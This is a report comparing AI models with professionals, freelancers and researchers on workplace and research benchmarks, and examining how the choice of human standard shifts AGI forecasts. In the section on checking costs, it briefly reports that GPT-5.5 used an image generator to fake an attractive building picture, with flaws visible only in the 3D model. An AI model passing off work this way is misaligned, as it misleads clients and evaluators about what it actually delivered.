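Many work assignments produce things that a program can't mark, such as reports, slide decks or floor plans. To compare AI with workers on these, researchers ask people which of two results is better, or whether a client would accept the AI's. The findings vary widely between tests. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test, but at least as well as freelancers on only 6% of the projects in another.

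### Deep research tools

A "deep research" tool takes a question, searches the web and writes a report with links to its sources, usually in under half an hour. Google released the first one in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own in February 2025.

OpenAI's tool runs a search, reads a document, uses what it found to choose the next search, and repeats this until it has enough to write. Older chatbots that drew on a company's documents usually searched only once, so a badly worded question could make them miss the right document.

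Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* describes how Rick Wolnitzek, a retired architect, asked OpenAI's tool for a building code checklist for a large educational building. Part of the official code was behind a paywall, so the tool pieced the rules together from state, county and city documents. It used 21 sources and wrote a 15,000-word checklist in 28 minutes. Wolnitzek rated the checklist at the level of an experienced professional's work and guessed that a person would need at least six to eight hours to write it.

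Wolnitzek was one of 19 readers of the newsletter who each sent in a difficult question from their own field. Each got one report from OpenAI's tool and one from Google's, without knowing which was which, and 16 preferred OpenAI's. Seven of the 19 rated OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional. Others compared the reports to the work of entry-level staff, interns or students. Most thought a person would need at least ten hours to match OpenAI's report, and four said a week.

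No person wrote a report on the same questions, so the working times were guesses and each reader had to imagine the "experienced professional". The readers also knew that both reports came from AI. Seven of 19 is 37%, with a margin of error of about 22 points. That margin assumes the readers were typical of their professions, and subscribers to an AI newsletter may not be. Much stronger models have since replaced the one behind that tool, so the panel's results are mainly of historical interest.

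That month Sam Altman posted that, by his "very approximate vibe", the tool could do a single-digit percentage of the world's economically valuable tasks. Every's *Does OpenAI's Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025) took this to mean 5%, treated each task as a job, and arrived at 8.2 million American workers. But if every worker handed 5% of their tasks to the tool, no whole job would disappear.

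### Finding facts

Search is the easiest part of a research assignment to score. BrowseComp, an OpenAI test, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model answers 91.5% of the questions correctly, against 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 89.3% by April 2026, so the test now barely separates the best models.

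OpenAI's table gives no human score, so it doesn't show whether 91.5% is better than a professional researcher would do. A human score would depend on who does the searching and for how long. In *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a separate test that adds images, the comparison group was people with PhD-level expertise using an ordinary web browser. They had up to 30 minutes per question and could stop earlier if they were making no progress. Someone who needed 40 minutes to find the answer would therefore count as having failed, although a paid analyst would often take the extra ten minutes.

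### GDPval

*GDPval*, also from OpenAI, compares AI with professionals on complete pieces of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, which gave them 44 occupations, including social workers, film editors and real estate agents.

The professionals in the comparison group had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They based 1,320 tasks on their own past work, and the published results cover 220 of these. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

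Another professional from the same occupation grades each task. The grader reads the request and ranks the unlabelled results, which takes over an hour per comparison. The threshold is a win or a tie against the expert's version. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

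An AI exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in its favour. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, it would score 55%. So Claude Opus 4.1 was probably a little below the experts and GPT-5.5 well above them, at least on these tasks.

The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict on one task is weak evidence.

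GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up to GDPval, has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly collected projects that clients had already paid for. They hired freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, to hand over past work, including the brief, the input files and the finished result. The index has 240 projects in 23 categories, such as architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours.

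Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with working freelancers. They recruited 358, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. To meet the threshold, the AI's result must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and a "reasonable client" must be willing to accept it. Three evaluators judge each result, and the majority decides.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5% on projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

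Some of the early improvement came from the software around the models. Ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that in the July round a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted it or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50, so the ranking partly reflects the budgets. The median project cost a human client $200, not much more than Fable 5's limit.

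The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts in 2025, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time:

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

Evaluators who passed 41% of results at random would agree only about half the time, so an equally high agreement rate would now be impressive. Better evidence of the evaluators' consistency comes from their comparisons of two AI results, where they picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

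The human level on this test is also below 100%. Freelancers supplied their own past work and probably didn't choose their worst. A second freelancer given the same brief would do worse than the first on some projects, just as a GDPval expert would lose some comparisons with another expert.

### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the rubric they would apply to an employee. The comparison group is therefore the staff of one organisation. To reach the threshold, a model must satisfy every item on the rubric, since a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over.

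Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results from an employee. For one chart, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still included too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The test got harder as AI improved. Epoch removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI can do lowers its average score, so the 65% understates how much of the original work it can handle. Newer models still haven't met the employee standard on the remaining tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models did.

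Upwork has used a similar all-or-nothing rule to grade AI agents on 322 real jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had accepted. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an agent that missed a critical one failed the whole job, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. Like METR's measurements of working time, this test leaves out jobs that people failed.

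| Test | Comparison group | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI panel | Professionals and junior staff, as each reader imagined them | The reader's own rating | 7 of 19 reports at or near experienced level (early 2025) |
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Win or tie in a blind comparison | 84.9% of tasks (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Upwork freelancers | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client | 41.3% of projects (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
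| Epoch AI's tasks | Epoch's own staff | Every item on the staff rubric | 65% of items, no model at the standard (October 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appears even when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5 won on 39% of GDPval tasks and passed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. GPT-5.5 won on 84.9% and passed 6.3%.

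Differences in pay don't explain the gap either. GDPval puts an average task at 404 minutes of expert time and $361, or about $54 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the dollar value by multiplying the experts' estimated hours by the median wage for the occupation, so it isn't what anyone earned. AI does worse against the freelancers, even though their average project works out at a lower rate, about $22 an hour.

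The kind of work is probably the main reason results differ between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval results are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, while much of the Remote Labor Index is visual and audio work that an agent has to look at or listen to to notice what is wrong. In 2025 evaluators found that 46% of the AI results on the Remote Labor Index were poor quality and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in some architecture projects the house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did pass some projects, including report writing, code for data visualisations, logos and audio editing.

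The choice of projects also made the index harder for AI. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which AI is good at, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the web platform. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D objects, hardware and animation, so better visual work may explain much of the jump to 41.3%.

A model's success can also depend on which part of an occupation a test covers. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI did worse on legal and IT work than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance jobs. A high score on the construction tasks shows that AI can write a builder's paperwork, but those tasks don't test the physical work of building.

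#### Length

GPT-5 and the other models in the original GDPval study won most often on tasks that took under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer on average, so length could account for part of the gap. Ifeng reports, however, that the assumption behind METR's time horizons, that work which takes people longer is harder for AI, holds in programming but not across the index's more varied projects, so the time a freelancer took would be a poor guide to whether an agent could do the same project.

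#### Missing context

GDPval requests contain a lot of guidance, such as where to find figures in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the requests at 42% of their original length, leaving out much of this guidance, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context for itself. Freelance briefs only had to contain enough information for a professional to finish the job, so agents probably had more to infer than in GDPval.

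Neither test includes work that requires talking to the client or colleagues, and METR's tasks don't either. Lee points out that people at work sometimes don't know at first which task needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

#### Preference and acceptance

GDPval asks which result is better, and the Remote Labor Index also asks whether a client would accept it. One might expect the extra condition to explain the low scores, but the evidence from GDPval suggests the opposite. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings called the AI's work bad or catastrophic, and another 23% called it better than the expert's after all. The remaining 48% or so called it acceptable but weaker. If every task that GPT-5 didn't win counts as a loss, the share of its work that experts would have accepted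 is roughly:

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 ≈ 0.82

So a test of acceptance alone would have roughly doubled GPT-5's GDPval score and widened the gap with the freelance projects further. The two rules also suit different employers. An employer choosing between an AI and a professional at the same price wants the better result, but one who is paying a hundredth of the price may settle for acceptable work.

#### The cost of checking

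An AI result is only useful if someone finds out whether it is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how long a task takes when a professional tries the AI once, checks the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes on a task that takes a professional 404 minutes on average, so it is about 90 times as fast. But the professional needs 109 minutes to review its result, which is good enough on 39% of tasks. If the professional does the task themselves whenever the result isn't good enough, the average time with GPT-5 is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without it.

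At these times, trying the AI saves time only if more than about 28% of its results are good enough. If 84.9% were, the professional would finish 2.3 times as fast. With a perfect AI, the professional would finish 3.6 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of checking would remain. Reviews should get shorter as people learn what a tool can do. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time managers spend checking human work, which would make AI look better if counted, and the cost of rare disasters, which would make it look worse. About 3% of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

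Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took only 11.4 minutes per result on average, but they could compare each one with the freelancer's finished version. A real client has no such version and may miss a serious fault. According to Fortune, reports that the consultancy Deloitte delivered to government clients in Australia and Canada in 2025 turned out to contain fabrications.

AI can't yet replace people in checking such projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the freelance projects, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate almost three times as high as human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 one about two and a half times as high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen its flaws.

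## How do AI agents compare with researchers on open-ended research?

The best AI models now do better than strong experts when the problem is fixed and a score shows whether each attempt is an improvement. On open-ended questions, agents can run all the experiments and still write a paper that specialists reject. Researchers can't check a new finding against a known answer, and much of their work is deciding what evidence would settle the question.

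### Experiments with a clear score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests "research taste", defined as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test supplies the problems, so it covers only designing and interpreting experiments.

They wrote eight AI research tasks and keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an example that isn't part of the test. In the example, the researcher builds a training set for a small language model by picking 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages. The score is how well the trained model predicts text, averaged over the nine languages. The collection has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but the two languages count equally, so one of the researcher's choices is how often to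 repeat the Zulu text.

The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the results without giving advice. This stops differences in coding skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), within a total of 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

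The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72), GPT-6 Astra (1.60) and Claude Opus 5 (1.29) also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no faster than the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

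A compute multiplier of 2.3 means it was roughly as if Opus 5.5 had reached the expert's final score after 17 of its 40 hours (40 / 2.3). But improvements get harder to find, so by the end its gain over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 14% larger than the expert's. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

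### How strong is the best of three experts?

TasteVal's human standard is the best expert attempt on each task. The 24 experts were split across eight tasks, so the standard is the best of about three people, with at least two on every task.

To see how high this standard is, imagine picking *n* people at random from a group and ranking the whole group. The *n* people divide the ranking into *n* + 1 stretches, counting the one below the weakest of them and the one above the strongest. No stretch is likely to be longer than any other, so each covers 1/(*n* + 1) of the group on average. The average position of the strongest person is therefore:

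*n* / (*n* + 1)

| People who attempt the task | Average percentile of the best | Chance that the best is below the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 25% |
| 3 | 75th | 12.5% |
| 5 | 83rd | 3% |
| 24 | 96th | 1 in 17 million |

So the standard is on average at about the 75th percentile of experts like those recruited. If all 24 experts had attempted every task, it would have been at about the 96th, and the same AI results would have looked worse. With three people per task, there is also a one-in-eight chance that all three are below the median, so on average one of the eight tasks has a standard that more than half of such experts would beat.

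The comparison favors the human experts in one respect, because it averages six runs by the model but keeps only the best human attempt. A model exactly as good as the typical expert would therefore score below 1. For the price of one expert's attempt, a lab could also run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

### Larger budgets

In METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. RE-Bench, from the same period, gave agents and experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits.

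In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this pattern by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a person yield the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI yields more improvement than the person for the same money, and above it, less.

METR estimated the human effort behind progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

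METR then let AI models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, work on a record from March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

At $2,500 for each 1% improvement, a person with a budget of $3,300 would gain about 1.3%, and so would an agent with a $3,300 horizon. With $10,000, a person would gain about 4%, while Opus 4.8 gained 1.5%. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and the horizon depends on it. If people needed $5,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's improvement would be worth $7,500 of human work instead of $3,750.

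TasteVal's results were very different. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending for four of their tasks, and Opus 5.5 consistently scored higher than the best expert for less money. The curves never crossed, so there was no horizon to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no clear evidence that the experts would overtake the models with more GPU time.

Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the speedrun study, which may explain much of this. The starting point probably matters too, because agents in the speedrun had to improve a program that people had been refining for nearly two years, whereas TasteVal's problems were new, so the easy improvements were still available.

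METR's study also leaves out the most common arrangement, a researcher who uses AI. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026 at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of work at METR's rate. In theory, someone who knows when to hand work to an AI should do better than either alone, but METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it.

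### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no score. They worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so no model could have seen the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects.

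For each research question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, GPU credits and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, provide things like passwords, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the project's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

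The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1.

The agents' initial ideas were close to the researchers'. But the agents tested them on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and dropped them when the results were negative. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

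Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

More time alone probably wouldn't have helped the agents, even though they had only six days and the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. The agents stopped with hours left and had spent less than half of their $3,000, although their papers didn't meet the agents' own standard.

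Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

The study has no human baseline in the usual sense, because no other researcher got the same question and the same six days. The agents had to satisfy the people who knew each question best, and a capable newcomer might have failed too. Conference acceptance is also an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. Scores of 1 and 2 are too low for this to matter much, but it would matter for an agent near the acceptance threshold.

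### Judging ideas

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs, so one organisation's staff set the standard, as in Epoch AI's test based on its own work.

Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These reports are consistent if a design can meet METR's bar without being one its staff would use. The ratings suggest progress within a year, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

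*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton at Anthropic, tests how well models judge other people's research ideas. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the official answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about ten points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

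Before any discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is also close to chance. Agreement rose after they discussed the proposals and dropped the ratings they were unsure of. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. Someone agreed but said that raising a model's effort setting was a more principled way to let it think longer.

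### What the successes have in common

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in three of these tests, so its results show how much the verdict depends on the kind of research.

| Test | Comparison group | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The best of about three experts per task | Matched the expert's final score (1.01), with a compute multiplier of 0.84 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Contributors to a public contest | Gained 1.5% on a budget that would buy a person about 4% |
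| Unpublished research questions | The papers' authors | Both papers rejected |

TasteVal and the speedrun both have a clear score and fast feedback. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, and a speedrun training run takes less than two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error.

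Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by withholding it on four tasks. The models knew there was a hidden score but not how the researchers calculated it. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts used for comparison had seen their scores, so a fair comparison would show the models doing better. Still, a clear score probably accounts for a good part of AI's success on tests like this.

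Feedback without a score seems to help agents much less than feedback with one. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got plenty of unscored feedback over many rounds. With a score, an agent can see which of two versions to keep, so it can make progress by trying things. When a reviewer remarks that the data look hand-picked, the agent still has to think of better data.

Models also seem to be poor at judging how much evidence they need. In TasteVal, the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The agents that dropped good ideas after one small test made a similar mistake. These mistakes matter less when a score is reliable and another attempt takes few resources.

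A lack of original ideas is a less convincing explanation, at least for TasteVal, because none of the experts' submissions included a component that was new to the literature. Of those submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none of these included a new component either. When the company Prime Intellect let newer models do research without internet access, the winning methods also all resembled existing ones.

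These tests provide little evidence about whether AI can choose a good question, because the models were usually given one. Even the agents whose papers failed started from the authors' own questions. METR's task of designing new tests comes closest to assessing this, since much of the work is deciding what to measure.

AI agents also don't always do best on tasks whose results a computer can check. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Programmers can test such code, so the low success rate must have another cause. Perhaps the code has to fit into large systems that OpenAI's engineers know well and the agents do not.

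## How much does the choice of comparison group move forecasts?

Someone who counts an agent that runs experiments well as AGI will expect AGI sooner than someone who also requires it to choose good questions. Comparing the dates that one person or group gives for a lower and a higher bar helps show how much sooner, because their view of how fast AI is improving is the same for both. In forecasts from the past year, the gap ranges from months to about six years. In older surveys it was decades, though question wording probably accounts for much of that.

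### One forecaster, two bars

In 2025 Shane Legg gave minimal AGI, which can do what people typically do, a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The Decoder reports that he expected full AGI, which covers the whole human range, three to six years later, or about 2031 to 2034. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with his 2028 forecast, according to CNA.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects a much shorter gap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both benchmarks compare AI with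 the best people, but the second covers nearly all tasks instead of only AI research. The gap is short because the first system would speed up the research that leads to the second.

Their dates moved a long way in a few months, although the bar did not change. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI, and Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. This three-year shift is as long as the shorter end of Legg's gap. Their methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of it arriving in 2027 is less than 50%, though not far less.

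In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts a 50% chance on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once AI reaches that level, he expects a median wait of under four years until it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He is less certain about the first date than about the gap. His 25% and 75% points are 2027 and 2045 for the first date, and one and ten years for the gap.

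Alexander expects a longer wait, with a median of ten years, between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He cites regulation and the roughly 20 years that personal computers took to spread through workplaces. His forecast therefore depends more on whether AI must be able to do the work or already be doing it than on whether it is compared with ordinary professionals or geniuses.

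Demis Hassabis has kept to one very high standard, but his dates have moved too. At Davos in January 2026, he added physical skill to his definition and put AGI five to ten years away, according to *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). A few months later he said 2030, plus or minus a year. By October his estimate was 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). That is at least two years earlier than the figures of Legg, his co-founder, imply for full AGI, which is a roughly similar standard. Marcus shares Hassabis's definition but thinks AGI won't arrive this decade.

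### Decades apart in older surveys

Attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 expected a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years. Raising the threshold to 99% of tasks doubled the forecast to 50 years (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*).

Katja Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap in their surveys of AI researchers, although their second definition didn't set an obviously higher bar than their first. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 respondents to the first survey gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, a much later date than they gave for high-level machine intelligence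 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, 2017). In the 2023 survey, the date for full automation was 2116, about 70 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

It makes little sense to forecast a later date for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Earlier questions in the survey may explain some of the gap. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when four specific jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last. This probably made them think of hard cases that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

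Both wordings compare AI with "human workers" without saying which ones, so a change of comparison group can't explain the 70-year gap between the forecasts. The forecasts were also unstable, as the date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 round and moved by 48 years in a single year. These surveys are good evidence that a small change in wording can affect forecasts much more than choosing a different group of people, though they are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

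### Two Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has a weaker and a stronger question about AGI. Both require one unified system to pass every task. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives an early wording of the weaker criteria, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a market that copies the stronger question.

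| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | A typical college-educated person could easily do everything | At least some humans could do everything |
| Conversation | A Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the AI |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam | At least 75% in every subject of a large academic test and 90% on average; 90% on interview-level programming problems |
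| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

The weaker question sets a higher bar than its reference to a "typical" person suggests. Three quarters of students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile, so someone scoring at that level would be typical only of a much stronger group than the test-takers.

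By February 2026, AI had reportedly met all of the four weaker criteria but the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) attributes this count to Ethan Mollick, who credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to meet every criterion, and these are three different models, though newer models could presumably do all three. It also requires a demonstration or a credible statement from a developer, so it can stay open after the ability exists.

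On 15 March 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the stronger question was September 2032, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. About 1,800 people had made forecasts. The robotics requirement probably makes the date later, since it needs a machine with hands. The gap between the two questions therefore doesn't measure the effect of the comparison group alone.

### What a higher bar costs in months

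If two bars differ only in the length of task that AI must handle, the time between them is easy to calculate. Let *k* be how many times longer the tasks are at the higher bar, and *D* the time in which AI's time horizon doubles:

extra time = *D* × log₂(*k*)

A bar ten times longer takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the rate reported in November 2026, that is about 12 months. At the seven months METR measured originally, it is about 23. Differences between people and standards from earlier in the report convert in the same way:

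| Change in the bar | Times longer | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a worker at the 16th percentile of a complex job to one at the 84th | 2.8 | 5 months | 10 months |
| From 50% to 80% success | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 months | 14 to 18 months |
| From a newcomer to someone who knows the project | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Ten times longer | 10 | 12 months | 23 months |

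While progress is this fast, choosing a strong professional over a weak one as the benchmark changes the forecast date by less than the AI Futures Project's methods differ from each other. The choice would matter more if progress slowed. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months by the end of the year, because AI companies could not keep scaling up one kind of training so quickly. The reported rate hadn't slowed by November.

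Forecasters sometimes change the level of performance they think a milestone requires. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought this required, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3). His median moved by roughly a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower requirement could account for about a third of the change.

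The calculation assumes that the trend holds and that both bars lie on one scale. The second assumption is weaker. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon matches their coding milestone, or whether any finite one does. The formula also can't compare a practitioner with someone who could never do the task. Most adults could not draft a merger agreement in any amount of time, so there is no ratio to use for *k*.

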